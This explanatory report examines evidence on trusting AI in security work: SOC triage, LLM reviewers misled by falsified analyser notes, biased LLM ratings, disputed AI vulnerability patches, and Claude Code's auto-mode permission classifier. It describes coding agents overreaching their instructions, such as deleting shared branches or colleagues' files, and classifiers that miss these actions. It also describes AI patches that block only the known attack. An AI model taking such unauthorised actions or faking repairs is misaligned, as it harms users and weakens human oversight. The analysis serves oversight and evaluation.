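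The example SOC handles 208 incidents a day, or about 530,000 in seven years. If the AI gives one verdict on each and 8% are wrong, it makes about 42,000 errors. Full automation loses money if more than one of those errors leads to a breach of average cost. Many of the errors would be harmless false alarms, so the AI may cause no more than one such breach, but 92% accuracy on a test is little evidence either way. The accuracy figures come mostly from multiple-choice tests, and many of the models tested are now obsolete.

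AI can save analysts time without reducing their scrutiny of dangerous alerts. In Bono's trial, analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than analysts without it. An SOC can use the time it saves on harmless alerts to investigate dangerous ones, but it then gives up some of the cost savings that justified the purchase.

### Showing analysts how confident the AI is

If analysts have little time to check, a good display might direct them to the verdicts that need it most. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested this on people. Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked 12 analysts and 12 graduate students to judge 16 simulated alerts each, four with each type of display:

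| Display beside the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence bar with optional written reasons | 82% | 19.1 |

Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. The better displays may have helped people catch the AI's errors, or may only have led them to follow it more often when it was right. Rajhans does not report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations, so it is unclear which happened. The study also had no condition without AI, and each percentage is based on only 96 decisions.

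The much larger effects in Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, come from a simulation with no human participants. A fixed rule plays the analyst and escalates every alert whose estimated probability of being an attack exceeds a threshold. These are the results for the simpler of two detection models:

| Simulated display | Escalation threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms |
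|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Raw confidence score | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Corrected score with a recommendation | 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 |

The 9% threshold follows from assuming that a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm (1 / (1 + 10) = 0.09). The rule is sensible under that assumption, but most of the improvement comes from escalating far more alerts. The simulation assumes that people who see a raw score will require 70% confidence and that people who see the recommendation will follow it. An experiment is needed to find out whether real analysts would do either. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned one with 40 people but have not run it.

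Thurner and colleagues propose a broader experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM. They would vary whether the LLM gives reasons, sources or a confidence level. To measure over-reliance, they would also have to plant wrong verdicts, as Bono did, and include intrusions as well as phishing emails. Comparing senior and junior analysts would test the common view among practitioners that inexperienced people trust AI too much. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than other analysts, possibly because junior staff handle more phishing reports in their daily work.

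## How reliable AI is as a security reviewer

AI systems now do original security research. On August 19, 2026, the security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol to discover a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to a timeline on Simon Willison's weblog, Wiz confirmed within two days that attackers could, without logging in, run their own code on sites built with Drupal or WordPress. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes a project in which the company's engineers used models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber to examine open-source software. In the first week, they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes.

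The same systems raise many false alarms. Trail of Bits warns that open-source maintainers have to separate real vulnerabilities from plausible false ones. *Scaling security reviews at 1Password* (Barker, 2026) describes SAGE, an AI reviewer that the password-manager company built for its own code. About two-thirds of security staff's reactions to its findings were thumbs-down. Staff may react more often to findings that annoy them, so the true share of bad findings could be lower.

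SAGE also collects the comments that staff leave on lines it did not flag, because these may point to flaws it missed. But the comments reveal a missed flaw only if a person spots it. Finding real flaws is only part of being a reliable reviewer. People also need to know how far to trust an AI when it clears code, rates a risk or reports that a flaw is fixed.

### When an AI reviewer over-relies on a tool

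A static analyser is a program that inspects code without running it. Developers often give its output to an LLM, which can over-rely on the analyser much as a person can over-rely on an LLM. Liu and Gao designed their experiment to measure how much LLMs do this.

Liu and Gao took C and C++ functions from open-source projects, each in two versions, one with a known vulnerability and one with the repair. A good reviewer should flag the vulnerable version and clear the repaired one. Liu and Gao's own analyser produced notes on the risky operations in each function, such as reading an item from a list. A note could give an assurance ("this position is checked first") or raise a concern ("nothing checks this position").

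The researchers then falsified some notes. In vulnerable functions, they replaced the relevant concerns with assurances that the missing check existed. In repaired functions, they added false warnings that a check was missing. A reader could refute the false notes from the code alone. For example, one cited line 12 as a check on a number, but that line only returned an error code. Liu and Gao compared the effect of each false note with that of true notes about the same operations, so the difference in effect came from whether the notes were true.

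The first four models were deepseek-chat, deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro and qwen-plus:

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, true notes | Vulnerable functions flagged, false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Repaired functions cleared, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
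| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False alarms made deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash significantly more accurate. An alarm directed the model to a particular line, where it found the supposedly missing check. After a false assurance, models more often repeated it as fact and moved on. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was measured on only 29 functions and could be due to chance.

Accuracy is a poor measure of this deference, because a model that flags almost everything will flag a vulnerable function whatever the notes say. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

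- assurance shift = Pr(model says safe, given false assurances) − Pr(model says safe, given true notes)
- alarm shift = Pr(model says vulnerable, given false alarms) − Pr(model says vulnerable, given true notes)
- asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The researchers devised this measure after seeing the first results, then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models: glm-5.2, kimi-k2.6, kimi-k3, deepseek-v4.1-flash, qwen3.7-plus, qwen3.7-max and qwen3.7-flash. On average, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points toward "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). Four of the seven models missed significantly more vulnerabilities after false assurances.

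The models could often have caught the false assurances if they had checked them. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in at least 80% of answers and false assurances in at least 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check each note against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. But it also rejected 45% of the true concerns.

None of the eleven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and most ran without an extended reasoning step. They were also weak reviewers when given no notes. Deepseek-chat found only 45% of the vulnerable functions. Deepseek-flash found 78% but cleared only 36% of the repaired ones. Both were right slightly less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stronger models may defer less. The tested models also saw each function in isolation, whereas an agent could look up the rest of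 the program.

### Which remedies worked

Liu and Gao first tried changing how they presented the notes to deepseek-chat. The most successful change recast every assurance as a claim to verify, which raised detection under false assurances by 18 points. The gain was much smaller and no longer statistically significant on functions they had not used to choose the change.

They then developed a remedy on one set of functions and tested it once on another. They had the model check every note against the code in a separate request, then showed the reviewing model which notes the code contradicted.

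| Remedy | Model | Functions tested | Vulnerabilities found without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances recast as claims | deepseek-chat | Those used to choose the remedy | 64% | 82% |
| Assurances recast as claims | deepseek-chat | New | 38% | 45% |
| Separate check of each note | deepseek-chat | Those used to choose the remedy | 59% | 72% |
| Separate check of each note | deepseek-chat | New | 54% | 66% |
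| Separate check of each note | qwen-plus | New | 78% | 84% |

All the figures are for audits with false assurances. The separate check clearly helped deepseek-chat on new functions and did not reduce its accuracy when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus could be due to chance. The check also doubles the number of requests to the model.

Some simpler remedies failed. Printing the cited line of code next to each note did not help, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not help against false ones, and it reduced detection by 10 points when the notes were true.

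If the LLM repeats a false assurance from the analyser, a person who reads only the LLM's verdict seems to have two sources that agree, although the LLM has only copied the analyser. The LLM's written reasons may not reveal this. Liu and Gao cite a study in which even correct verdicts often came with invented or unverifiable reasoning.

There is evidence that telling a model a code change is free of bugs makes it less likely to detect flaws, but one test of 100 samples found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

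LLMs are better suited to judging an analyser's alarms, because they tend to check the alarms. In an industrial study that Liu and Gao cite, an LLM removed most of an analyser's false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. The danger is greater when a company also passes on the analyser's assurances unchecked.

### Choosing security controls

Risk assessment often means deciding what to protect first with a limited budget. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested whether LLMs can choose controls, such as a second login step or a backup system, for seven scenarios based on real attacks. They described each scenario as an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take to reach a target.

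The risk is the attacker's chance of success on the best remaining path:

risk = the highest value, over all paths, of p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Each p is the attacker's chance of completing one step. Suppose an intruder can reach a customer database through a phishing email or an exposed remote login, and the company can afford two controls. Two strong email controls might reduce the chance of success through phishing to 2% but leave it at 100% through the remote login, so the risk is still 100%. One email control and a weaker login control that reduced those chances to 10% and 50% would halve the risk.

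ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose a set of controls at several budgets. For comparison, the researchers added the best set according to an exact solver, two sets chosen by simple rules and one deliberately poor set. Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5.2 then rated all eight sets from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("excellent") without knowing where they came from.

On the simpler graphs, the LLMs chose controls almost as well as the solver. The raters gave the solver's choices the highest average score (4.82), followed by the LLMs' choices (4.29 to 4.63) and the poor choices (1.76). So the models had some ability to plan and to judge.

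The raters' judgement became less reliable as the problems grew. A correlation of −1 between risk and rating would mean that they ranked the choices in exactly the right order. The correlation was −0.87 for the smallest graph, which had two attack paths, and −0.27 for the largest, which had 44. Among the LLMs, Claude made the choices closest in risk to the solver's, but these received the lowest average rating of the four. On the three most complex graphs, the raters placed Claude's choices about two ranks too low.

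Part of this disagreement may come from the scoring rather than poor reasoning. The models saw only descriptions such as "high effectiveness, low confidence", while the solver used numbers the researchers did not disclose. With those numbers, a control with high effectiveness and low confidence scored higher than one with medium effectiveness and high confidence, but a sensible expert could prefer the second. Malacaria and Zhang say the solver's choice is best only under their assumptions, because nobody can observe how effective each control is.

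### Labels and scores

The effect of labels doesn't depend on those assumptions, because the researchers changed only the name of a set of controls. They called the deliberately poor choice the "optimal defender" and asked the same four models to rate it again. They did this with three versions of the instructions:

| Instructions to the raters | Poor choice, no label | Poor choice, called "optimal" | Solver's choice, no label | Poor choice scored higher |
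|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge risk reduction, in words | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| Judge strengths and weaknesses, in words | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| Judge strengths and weaknesses, in numbers | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

The label raised the poor choice's score by about two points with each set of instructions. The results were worst with numerical scores, mainly because those scores were already close together. Without labels, the solver's choice scored about 3 points higher than the poor one when the raters judged risk reduction in words, but only 1.4 points higher when they gave numbers. The researchers had not told the models to use the whole range of numbers, so clearer instructions might have helped.

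A manager who asks an LLM to review "our recommended security plan" may therefore get a better rating than the plan deserves. Two easy precautions are removing the word "recommended" and asking the model to compare several unnamed plans by how much each reduces a stated risk.

The models' ratings are also unreliable without the attack graph. When it was left out and the controls' names were hidden, the models gave the highest average rating (5.42) to a rule that simply buys the most effective controls, and rated the solver's choice 4.31. An expert could not have judged the attack paths from that information either. The instructions required a rating, so the models gave one, and a reader who saw only the scores would not know that essential evidence was missing.

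Malacaria and Zhang recommend averaging the ratings of several models to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. With the second set of instructions, only ChatGPT gave unusually high ratings to the rule that buys the most effective controls. However, they did not test how much averaging improves accuracy. The misleading label led all four models to rate the poor choice higher, so averaging made the result steadier but did not remove the bias. When models share a mistake like this, people can misread their agreement as independent confirmation.

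The models did better when the researchers asked them to write a program that calculates the best controls. Four newer or differently configured versions (ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2 Expert) wrote programs that found an optimal answer on every graph they finished. ChatGPT's program ran out of time on one of 36 graphs and Gemini's on seven. An organisation can test such a program on small cases with known answers, which it cannot do with a model's opinion.

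### LLMs in place of security experts

Some researchers hope that LLMs can answer surveys in place of security experts, who are busy and hard to recruit. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, compared six SOC professionals with six models answering as those people: GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small versions of Llama 3. Each model answered the survey ten times from a description of each person's job, experience and employer.

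The models rarely gave the same answers as the experts they were role-playing. The experts also disagreed with one another, while the models tended toward moderate answers and general good practice.

In a second test, the models had to reproduce the overall results of a survey of 20 practitioners. Each model gave almost the same distribution of answers every time, but most distributions differed substantially from the real one. A third test used annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020, and added GPT-3.5-turbo. The models' answers did not follow the changes in practitioners' answers over the years.

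This is limited evidence about whether LLMs can judge risk. The models are old, and six people are too few to represent the profession. The questionnaire also included questions about the respondents' workplaces, such as how many alerts they received each day. A job description doesn't include that information, so even a model with good judgement could not supply it.

The second test does show why repeating a question is a weak check. Someone who asks a model ten times how likely a breach is may get ten similar answers and mistake them for expert consensus. If real experts would give very different estimates, the agreement hides how uncertain the risk is. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using LLMs to try out survey questions and suggest hypotheses, but still asking people for expert judgement.

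### The dispute over AI repairs

Developers who repair code with AI have to judge whether a patch is complete, and researchers disagree about how often it is. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of AI patches were complete and left the rest of the program's behaviour intact. The consultancy Trail of Bits wrote in a critical review that this benchmark "misrepresents AI patching". Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* reports that the review found 86% of patches blocked the attack the researchers had supplied.

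In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe how 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with special access for security work, on six recent vulnerabilities. These included flaws in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim, and fixing each one required changes in several places. Some runs allowed a single attempt, some let the model improve its patch with feedback from a validator, and others let it explore freely. The researchers combined these three setups with nine sets of instructions and ran every combination 20 times, which produced 540 patches per model and vulnerability, or 6,480 in total. They excluded 400 runs in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

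The two headline figures measure different things:

| What counts as success | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied attack no longer works | Trail of Bits' review | 86% of 3,067 patches |
| The vulnerability is closed and no new one appears | 1Password | 46.1% of 6,080 patches |
| The same, and other behaviour does not change | 1Password | 26.0% of 6,080 patches |

A complete repair has to stop the supplied attack, but a fake fix can stop it too. So if 86 out of 100 patches block the attack, at most 86 are complete repairs, and there may be far fewer. Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself says the 86% figure is too generous as a measure of repair.

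In one of 1Password's examples, a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, let an attacker's text reach a component that could run it as a command. Both models often wrote patches that changed certain characters in the text. This stopped the known attack but left the unsafe component in place, and a differently written attack might still reach it. The proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as closing a vulnerability had a weakness of this kind, so the 46.1% includes some fragile repairs.

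Trail of Bits also objected to the test conditions. Some instructions told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and the researchers used only the default reasoning settings. The success rate was 31% when models received correct information and 15% when they received wrong information about the cause or the repair. But removing the misleading instructions raises the overall rate only from 26% to 31%, so they explain little of the gap to 86%. 1Password has acknowledged that its constraints may have held the models back and says the next step is to test stronger verification.

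Neither figure compares AI with people. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* points out that the paper examined human repairs to only two programs and that the first human repair was defective in both. Two cases are too few to estimate a human success rate, but they suggest that 26% might not be unusually bad for vulnerabilities this difficult.

Both sides also have connections to the companies or people involved. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI, which made one of the two models. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits was the previous employer of all three people who wrote the 1Password paper. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research on AI patching.

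PatchBench, a separate benchmark covering a wider range of flaws in C and C++ programs, produced a result between these two figures. Wheeler reports that AI agents correctly repaired about half of the flaws. The best agent repaired 59%, and no agent could repair 67 of the 213. The researchers tried to stop agents from reproducing memorised fixes, and tested the repairs against more than the original attack. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that other benchmarks often don't distinguish between stopping a crash and fixing the bug that caused it.

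The work of finding out which patches are good may matter more to a developer than how many are good. 1Password spent an average of $2.11 per attempt with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automatic validation. If each model succeeded 26% of the time, a complete patch would cost about $8 to $11. But there would be roughly three defective patches for each complete one, and Mierczuk and colleagues argue that telling them apart often takes as much understanding as writing a good patch. Anthropic made a similar point in its response to 1Password, recommending tests that run the patched program and a final review by experts.

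### Which security judgements are cheap to check

One working example can prove that a flaw exists, but no single test can prove that none does. This makes some AI answers much cheaper to check than others:

| AI's answer | A cheap check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "This code is vulnerable" | Run a harmless demonstration of the attack | If it fails, a different attack may still work |
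| "Line 12 checks the user's input" | Read line 12 | Whether the check is sufficient |
| "This patch stops the known attack" | Run the attack again | Other routes to the same flaw, and new flaws |
| "These controls minimise the risk in this model" | Compare the result with a solver's | Whether the model fits the real organisation |
| "This code is safe" | None | Every attack that nobody has tried |
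| "This risk is low" | None | How likely an attack is and what it would cost |

The checks are easy only once someone has the materials. A developer may need a safe copy of the system before running an attack, and building an attack graph takes expertise. A successful demonstration shows that a flaw is real, but not how much it matters to the organisation.

An AI's assurance that code is safe is harder to check than a flaw it reports, because the assurance covers everything the AI did not find. More tests can make it more credible, and mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a particular kind of flaw, but both take longer than reproducing one attack. Risk ratings are even harder to check. If a manager accepts an estimated 5% chance of a breach this year and no breach follows, the estimate could have been right, much too high or much too low. Asking the AI again with neutral labels can expose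 an unstable rating, but a rating that stays the same may still be wrong.

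## Handing approval decisions to an AI

A developer who works with an AI agent makes small security judgements all day, because the agent keeps asking for permission to act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to send these requests to the user by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions. In this mode, a second AI model judges the riskier actions and the user sees few prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the main evidence for the change. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

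### What a permission prompt asks

In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that would edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the user allows or refuses each one. To decide well, the user has to work out what the action will do and whether it is within what they asked for.

Approval prompts often show a command but not its effects, which makes it hard to tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let actions through without prompts, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge the action. People mostly report accidents, so these counts do not show how often approval goes wrong.

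Only the user knows for certain whether they asked for an action. If someone types "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel copies of a project's code), the agent may propose deleting copies on a server that colleagues also use. The agent's proposed command can be clear and still do more than the user intended.

### Why people approve prompts and reject plans

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from 93% in March 2026. The company sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, but a high approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

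Claude Code can also write a plan before it starts work and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans, which Anthropic takes as evidence that they scrutinise plans more closely than individual approval prompts. This is plausible, because a plan arrives once, at the start of a task, while prompts can arrive hundreds of times a day. Plans and previews of file changes are also the most informative ways for an agent to ask for approval, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Most prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line.

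But users often reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. In Claude Code, the option to reject a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change. Someone who would prefer a different database counts as rejecting the plan, just like someone who notices that it would delete customer records. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, so the gap between 3% and 39% does not measure how much better people are at spotting danger in plans.

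Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence of fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may just be tired of being asked.

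Developers who carefully review the code their AI agents write do not seem to be much more careful about approving the agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands, without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the others, but the difference was not significant.

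Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The survey can't show what causes the difference.

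Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Earlier Anthropic research, summarised by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them have stopped checking each action in advance and watch for trouble instead.

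### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the version that the company released in March. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code checks whether the action needs a judgement at all. Reading and searching files cannot change anything, so these actions go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Narrow rules that the user has written still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program.
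2. Everything else goes to the classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow or block. It starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons step by step about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it.
4. If the model still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and gives the agent the reason. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

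In the example of the old branches, auto mode would list the branches without a classifier check, but the classifier would check the command to delete them from the shared server. Anthropic says auto mode should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so these cannot lead it to approve an action, or the results of earlier commands, such as a list of running jobs. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. However, without the command results, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

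Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond its instructions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step can only release actions that the filter has flagged. It removes nearly all the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

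The 17% is a rough figure. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### The test with a planted command

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

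The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

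| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

People caught so few of the classifier's misses partly because they tended to miss the same commands. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of its 116 misses (13.6%), but they blocked only 6. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if all 1,053 trials were independent. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, so the trials may not have been independent. If it used only a few, most of the 116 misses could come from one or two commands that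 looked harmless to both people and the classifier.

### When dangerous actions are rare

The study gave every tester one dangerous command, but in ordinary work dangerous actions are probably far rarer. Suppose an agent attempts 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 89% blocks 89 of them and lets 11 through. If it also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, that adds about 400 false alarms. Only 89 of its 489 blocks, or about 18%, are then real. The share depends heavily on how common danger is:

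| Dangerous actions in 100,000 | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 89 | 11 | 400 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 890 | 110 | 396 | 69% |

The 89% rate comes from commands planted in the August study, while the 0.4% rate comes from Anthropic employees' ordinary work with the March version. That version of the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the classifier now runs by default on Claude Sonnet 5. Changes that helped it catch more dangerous actions may also have changed how often it blocks harmless ones.

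False alarms do less harm in auto mode than in a security operations centre, because the agent can usually try another approach without involving anyone. They matter more when a person has to decide whether to overrule the block.

Because so many blocks may be false alarms, the number of blocks is weak evidence of how useful the classifier is. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contained a block and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviewed 26 actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one block. One Gusto engineer did say the blocks they had seen made sense.

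Having people approve every action as well would take a lot of time for few extra catches. In the study, people caught 6 extra commands for every 1,053 dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that is one extra catch for about every 175,000 prompts, or about 240 hours of clicking at 5 seconds a prompt. People who read every prompt closely would catch more but would need far longer.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

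Anthropic is judging its own product, and the design of the planted-command study may have favoured the classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. Developers may read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk, just as Shaw and Nave's participants resisted wrong advice better when they had money at stake and received feedback. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

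The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real overreaching actions, because an inserted command has little to do with what the user asked for. When an agent overreaches, the action is usually related to the task, and the classifier's main weakness in March was treating a related request as consent.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command.

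Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked in the same sessions, and a person who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

None of this is likely to reverse the result, because the testers would have had to block more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. But the gap, 13.6% against 89%, may differ for developers working on their own systems.

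Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. An AI model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

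These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 10 sessions in each mode involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all of them, along with 150 other sessions in manual mode and 400 in auto mode. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. Users also choose their mode. If they switch to manual approval for work on live systems, those sessions will contain more serious accidents because there is more to break. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the study with planted commands.

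Whether auto mode makes someone safer also depends on how they handled approvals before. In March, Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Someone who used to click through prompts is closer to the first group. If that person would have caught about 14% of dangerous commands, they are not over-relying on AI by leaving the decision to a classifier that catches several times as many, even though it still makes mistakes.

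Auto mode has benefits apart from safety. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it propose about 25% more code changes. But these customers chose to adopt it and may have been increasing their use of agents anyway.

### When nobody has stated what is allowed

An independent test produced much worse results for the classifier. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and two other agents on 128 routine jobs, such as cancelling programs and deleting old files. The instructions were deliberately incomplete. For example, a request to delete outdated files for a range of projects did not mention that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

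Claude Code's agent attempted 24 actions that the answer key did not allow, and the product's classifier let 13 of them through (54%). It also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions (37%). With numbers this small, there is no clear evidence that the classifier could tell the two kinds apart. It was also inconsistent, letting through 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions when Yang and colleagues submitted them twice more. The other two products did worse. Qwen Code let through 80% of the actions that its own agent should not have taken, and OpenAI's Codex let through 93%.

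Most of these errors were not failures of reasoning. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as only files in the test environment that belonged to a particular user and program. They tested the same actions again:

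| Product | Forbidden actions allowed, original request | With permitted scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With permitted scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The sentence stating the scope helped the agents even more. When all the jobs were repeated with it included, no agent attempted a forbidden action. Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier cut Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the reasoning stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

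Stating the scope did not remove every error. Codex often identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway because the likely damage was limited. Classifiers without access to the results of earlier commands also performed poorly when an action named only a job number, since the number does not show who owns the job.

These percentages do not estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use. Yang and colleagues chose tasks with missing rules and took the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. Real users may forget a restriction or get it wrong. The test does explain how a classifier can block 89% of obviously dangerous commands and still allow half of the actions a particular user would have forbidden. For example, a classifier cannot distinguish deleting a colleague's files from deleting the user's own unless someone has said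 whose files they are.

A person approving the same actions would know which files were theirs only if they read the prompt and it showed each file's owner. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how many of the 13 misses a user would have caught.

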